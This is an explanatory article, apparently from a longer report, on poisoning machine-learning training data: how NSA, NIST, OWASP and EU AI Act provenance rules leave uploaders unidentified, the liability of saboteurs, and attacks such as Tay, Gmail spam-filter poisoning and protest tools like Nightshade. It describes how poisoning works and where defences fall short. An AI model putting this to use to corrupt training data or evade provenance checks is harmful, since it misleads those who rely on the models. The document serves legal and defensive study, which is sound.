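The NSA wants organisations to record where their data came from and what happened to it, in a signed, append-only database. If someone permanently resizes or crops a picture, the organisation should store the result as a new entry and document the change. The trainer should check the database's certificate at each training run and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the data.

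These measures would help answer an account-holder who claims that an employee changed his label, but would help less against one who denies sending the photograph. The NSA wants original data signed, but doesn't specify who should sign data that comes from an outsider. It also recommends signing a dataset on arrival, but the skin-lesion company's signature would not identify the sender. The NSA comes closest to identifying uploaders when it recommends content credentials, which are signed details attached to a media file. Creators can include information about themselves in these credentials.

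The NSA also suggests that buyers require a formal certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data. The skin-lesion company could have signed one honestly before the doctors complained, because nobody there knew about the thirty false labels.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences, recommends that trainers protect datasets with evidence of their provenance and integrity, and that publishers provide hashes. In one passage, NIST suggests adding this protection after a trainer has cleaned the data, but a record that starts at that point can't show what an uploader originally sent. NIST mentions identity checks for people who query a finished model. Its advice on poisoning does not extend these checks to people who supply training data, even though it recognises that developers collect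 feedback from large numbers of participants.

OWASP (2026) lists data and model poisoning among the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. In its longer guide to development-time threats, OWASP advises developers to record each dataset's origin, version, collection method, hash and authors or suppliers. They may also record which people or groups had access to the dataset throughout its life. An access record would help the skin-lesion company determine whether an employee could have changed a label. OWASP names fake accounts as a route for poisoning, but its controls specific to poisoned data deal with the data and the model, not with who holds an account.

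Marshall and colleagues come closer to addressing the individual uploader. They told Microsoft's engineers to ask who can contribute to a dataset and whether the team controls how entries are added, changed and deleted. They also asked whether engineers could trace a problem to its entry into the dataset, adding, "If not, is that a problem?" These are questions for a design review, and a team can answer "no" and proceed.

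One of their examples shows why recording the origin of a dataset is not enough. A company trains a model on oil prices from a well-known website, and an intruder then breaks into the site and changes the figures. The company's records would lead investigators to the website's owner, who could truthfully deny altering anything.

| Guidance | Origin of the dataset | History of each record | Identity of each uploader |
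|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Yes | Yes, including later changes | No, though anyone who revises data should sign the revision |
| NIST | Yes | Hashes of downloaded data | No |
| OWASP | Yes | Hashes and processing steps | No, though developers may record who had access |
| Marshall and colleagues | Yes | Asks whether the team could trace a problem | Asks who can contribute |

A company could follow all this advice and still have only an email address for account 1187.

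### Provenance standards and inventories

In 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, released its Data Provenance Standards, a common set of fields for describing datasets that businesses exchange. The fields include who issued the dataset, where it came from, when and how it was created, and what its licence permits. The skin-lesion company could complete one form for all its photographs. It could instead complete one for each account's uploads, but the account-holder could dispute a form he had never signed.

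IBM, a member of the alliance, reported that it approved data for use faster when it tested the standards. This is some evidence that large companies find the standards useful, though IBM helped create them. It doesn't show that the forms would settle a dispute with an uploader.

A machine-learning bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a model, such as its datasets, software and any earlier model it builds on. One common format is CycloneDX, which OWASP maintains and the standards body Ecma International has adopted as ECMA-424. OWASP thinks a useful inventory should identify who made each claim, state how complete the inventory is, link the claims to evidence that others can check, and remain available after the model is retired. OWASP also warns that an inventory by itself "blocks nothing", because somebody has to build a check that uses it.

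An inventory for the skin-lesion classifier might list the photographs on a single line, with a version number and a hash. That line could protect the account-holder from a false accusation, even though it does not name him, if the hashed file listed every label and account number and an outsider had saved the inventory before the dispute.

There seems to be no reliable public count of how many trainers keep these inventories. Ecma's approval shows that the industry has agreed on a format, but not that most developers use it.

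### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of high-risk systems, which include some medical devices and recruitment software. Three of its articles are relevant to poisoned data.

Article 10, on data governance, requires a provider to manage how it collects data, where the data comes from, and how people label and clean it. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also describe their provenance and the labelling procedures in its technical documentation, which it must keep for ten years after the system goes on the market. The skin-lesion company might satisfy the provenance requirement by writing that 2,000 volunteers uploaded photographs through its website and labelled them. Article 10 does not expressly require it to record which volunteer supplied each photograph.

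Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The requirement concerns the system in operation, which limits its use against a denial. The logs are meant to help people identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor how the system performs. For the skin-lesion classifier, an entry might show that a clinic submitted a photograph at 10:14 and that version 3 labelled it "mole". Account 1187 would not appear in the entry, because the account-holder uploaded his photographs before version 3 existed.

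The Act does require one kind of log to identify a person. Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data must record who verified the results, but that person checks outputs and does not supply training data. If a clinic's corrections went into the next round of training, an operational log could also serve as a submission record, but Article 12 does not require it to name the doctor who made the correction. Providers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, and a poisoned model might take longer than that to fail.

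Article 15 names data poisoning and requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate the training data. A company would struggle to respond to such an attack if it could not find the attacker's other records, so Article 15 gives it a good reason to keep account numbers with the photographs. But it could also comply in other ways, such as by having dermatologists check every label, and then it might never need to know who sent a bad one.

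These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. A skin-cancer classifier would probably fall under the later date, as a medical device.

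### What an uploader might have to pay

The AI Act's duties fall on the company, so a claim against an uploader has to rest on other law, most simply contract. If the account-holder accepted terms that prohibited false labels, the company could sue him for breaking them, though its chances would depend heavily on the wording. A promise that every label is correct would make him liable for honest mistakes. That is harsh on a volunteer, and a court might refuse to enforce such a promise against a consumer. A promise not to submit labels he knows to be false would be fairer, but the company would have to prove that he knew the labels were false.

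In English and American law, damages for breach of contract generally cover losses that the parties could have foreseen. The cost of removing thirty photographs and retraining the classifier would probably count. The company might find it harder to recover lost sales or compensation paid to patients, especially if it released the classifier without testing it on each kind of melanoma. Deliberate lying can increase the damages, because in English law someone who wins a claim for deceit can recover losses that flow directly from the lie even if nobody could have foreseen them.

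Most volunteers could not pay such a bill, so a trainer may do better to make an intermediary responsible. OWASP recommends using supplier agreements to cover provenance, security and liability for compromised data. If a labelling firm guarantees its work, the trainer can claim against the firm without proving which worker chose the false labels. The firm still has to deal with the worker's denial, but it has payment records that the trainer lacks.

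A patient whose melanoma the classifier missed could also have a claim even if no one finds the saboteur. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product without proof of negligence, and it can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that a third party contributed to the harm. The company would have to pay her and then try to recover the money from the uploader, and it would bear the loss itself if gaps in its records prevented that.

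### When false data becomes computer misuse

The holder of account 1187 had permission to use the website, but that may not protect him under computer-misuse laws, even though they are mainly aimed at intruders. In the United Kingdom, it is an offence to carry out an act in relation to a computer, knowing that the act is unauthorised, if the person intends to impair a program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so.

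A British case from 2006, *DPP v Lennon*, suggests how a court might treat his permission. A teenager had sent about five million emails to his former employer. The trial judge dismissed the case because an email server exists to receive emails. The High Court disagreed, ruling that the employer's consent to receive ordinary messages did not cover messages sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could similarly argue that the skin-lesion company's invitation to submit labels did not cover labels designed to corrupt its classifier. The analogy is imperfect because five million emails obviously threaten a server, while the website stored the thirty false labels as its designers intended.

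The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally cause unauthorised damage to a protected computer by knowingly transmitting information. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected, and damage includes impairing the integrity of data. A victim can also sue if its losses reach $5,000 in a year or if the conduct could have impaired someone's medical diagnosis, so the skin-lesion company might not need to show a large financial loss.

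But American courts may hesitate to treat breaking a website's rules as a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. The ruling concerned a different part of the Act from the provision on damage, so it would not settle a poisoning case, but it does give the account-holder an argument that misusing a website is different from breaking into it.

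### The lack of poisoning cases

No court appears to have published a judgment holding an uploader liable for poisoning training data. In the closest reported dispute, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was suing a former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), Reuters reported in November 2024. ByteDance accused him of deliberately sabotaging the training of an AI model by tampering with code. An employer can examine its own systems and knows whom it hired, so it has an easier task than a website dealing with a pseudonymous volunteer.

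Attacks have happened despite the absence of judgments, and NIST describes three. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, less than a day after its release, because Twitter users had poisoned it through their conversations. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, to make detectors misclassify that family. NIST does not mention anyone being sued or prosecuted over these attacks. A case over Tay would have been especially difficult to bring, since many users took part and some could have said they were only joking.

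### Is protest poisoning lawful?

A protester's legal liability probably depends on where she puts the data. An artist who runs her own pictures through Nightshade and posts them on her own website has promised nothing to a company that copies them. To convict her of the British offence, a prosecutor would have to show that publishing a picture there was an unauthorised act in relation to the company's computer. That seems hard to show when the company's own crawler collected the picture. Her position would be stronger if she had asked companies not to crawl the site.

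Poison Fountain's organisers are more exposed to prosecution because their public statement would make their intention easy to prove, though a prosecutor would still need to prove the other elements of the offence. Intention would be much harder to prove against a website owner who only added one of Poison Fountain's links.

An artist takes a much greater risk if she uploads the same altered pictures to a platform whose terms forbid them. She would be breaking an agreement, and the platform could use the reasoning in *Lennon* to argue that its invitation never covered poisoned files. A good motive is not generally a defence to breach of contract, though her objection to AI companies might win her some sympathy. If she had announced the protest under her own name, it would also be harder for her to use the easiest denial, that somebody else uploaded the pictures.
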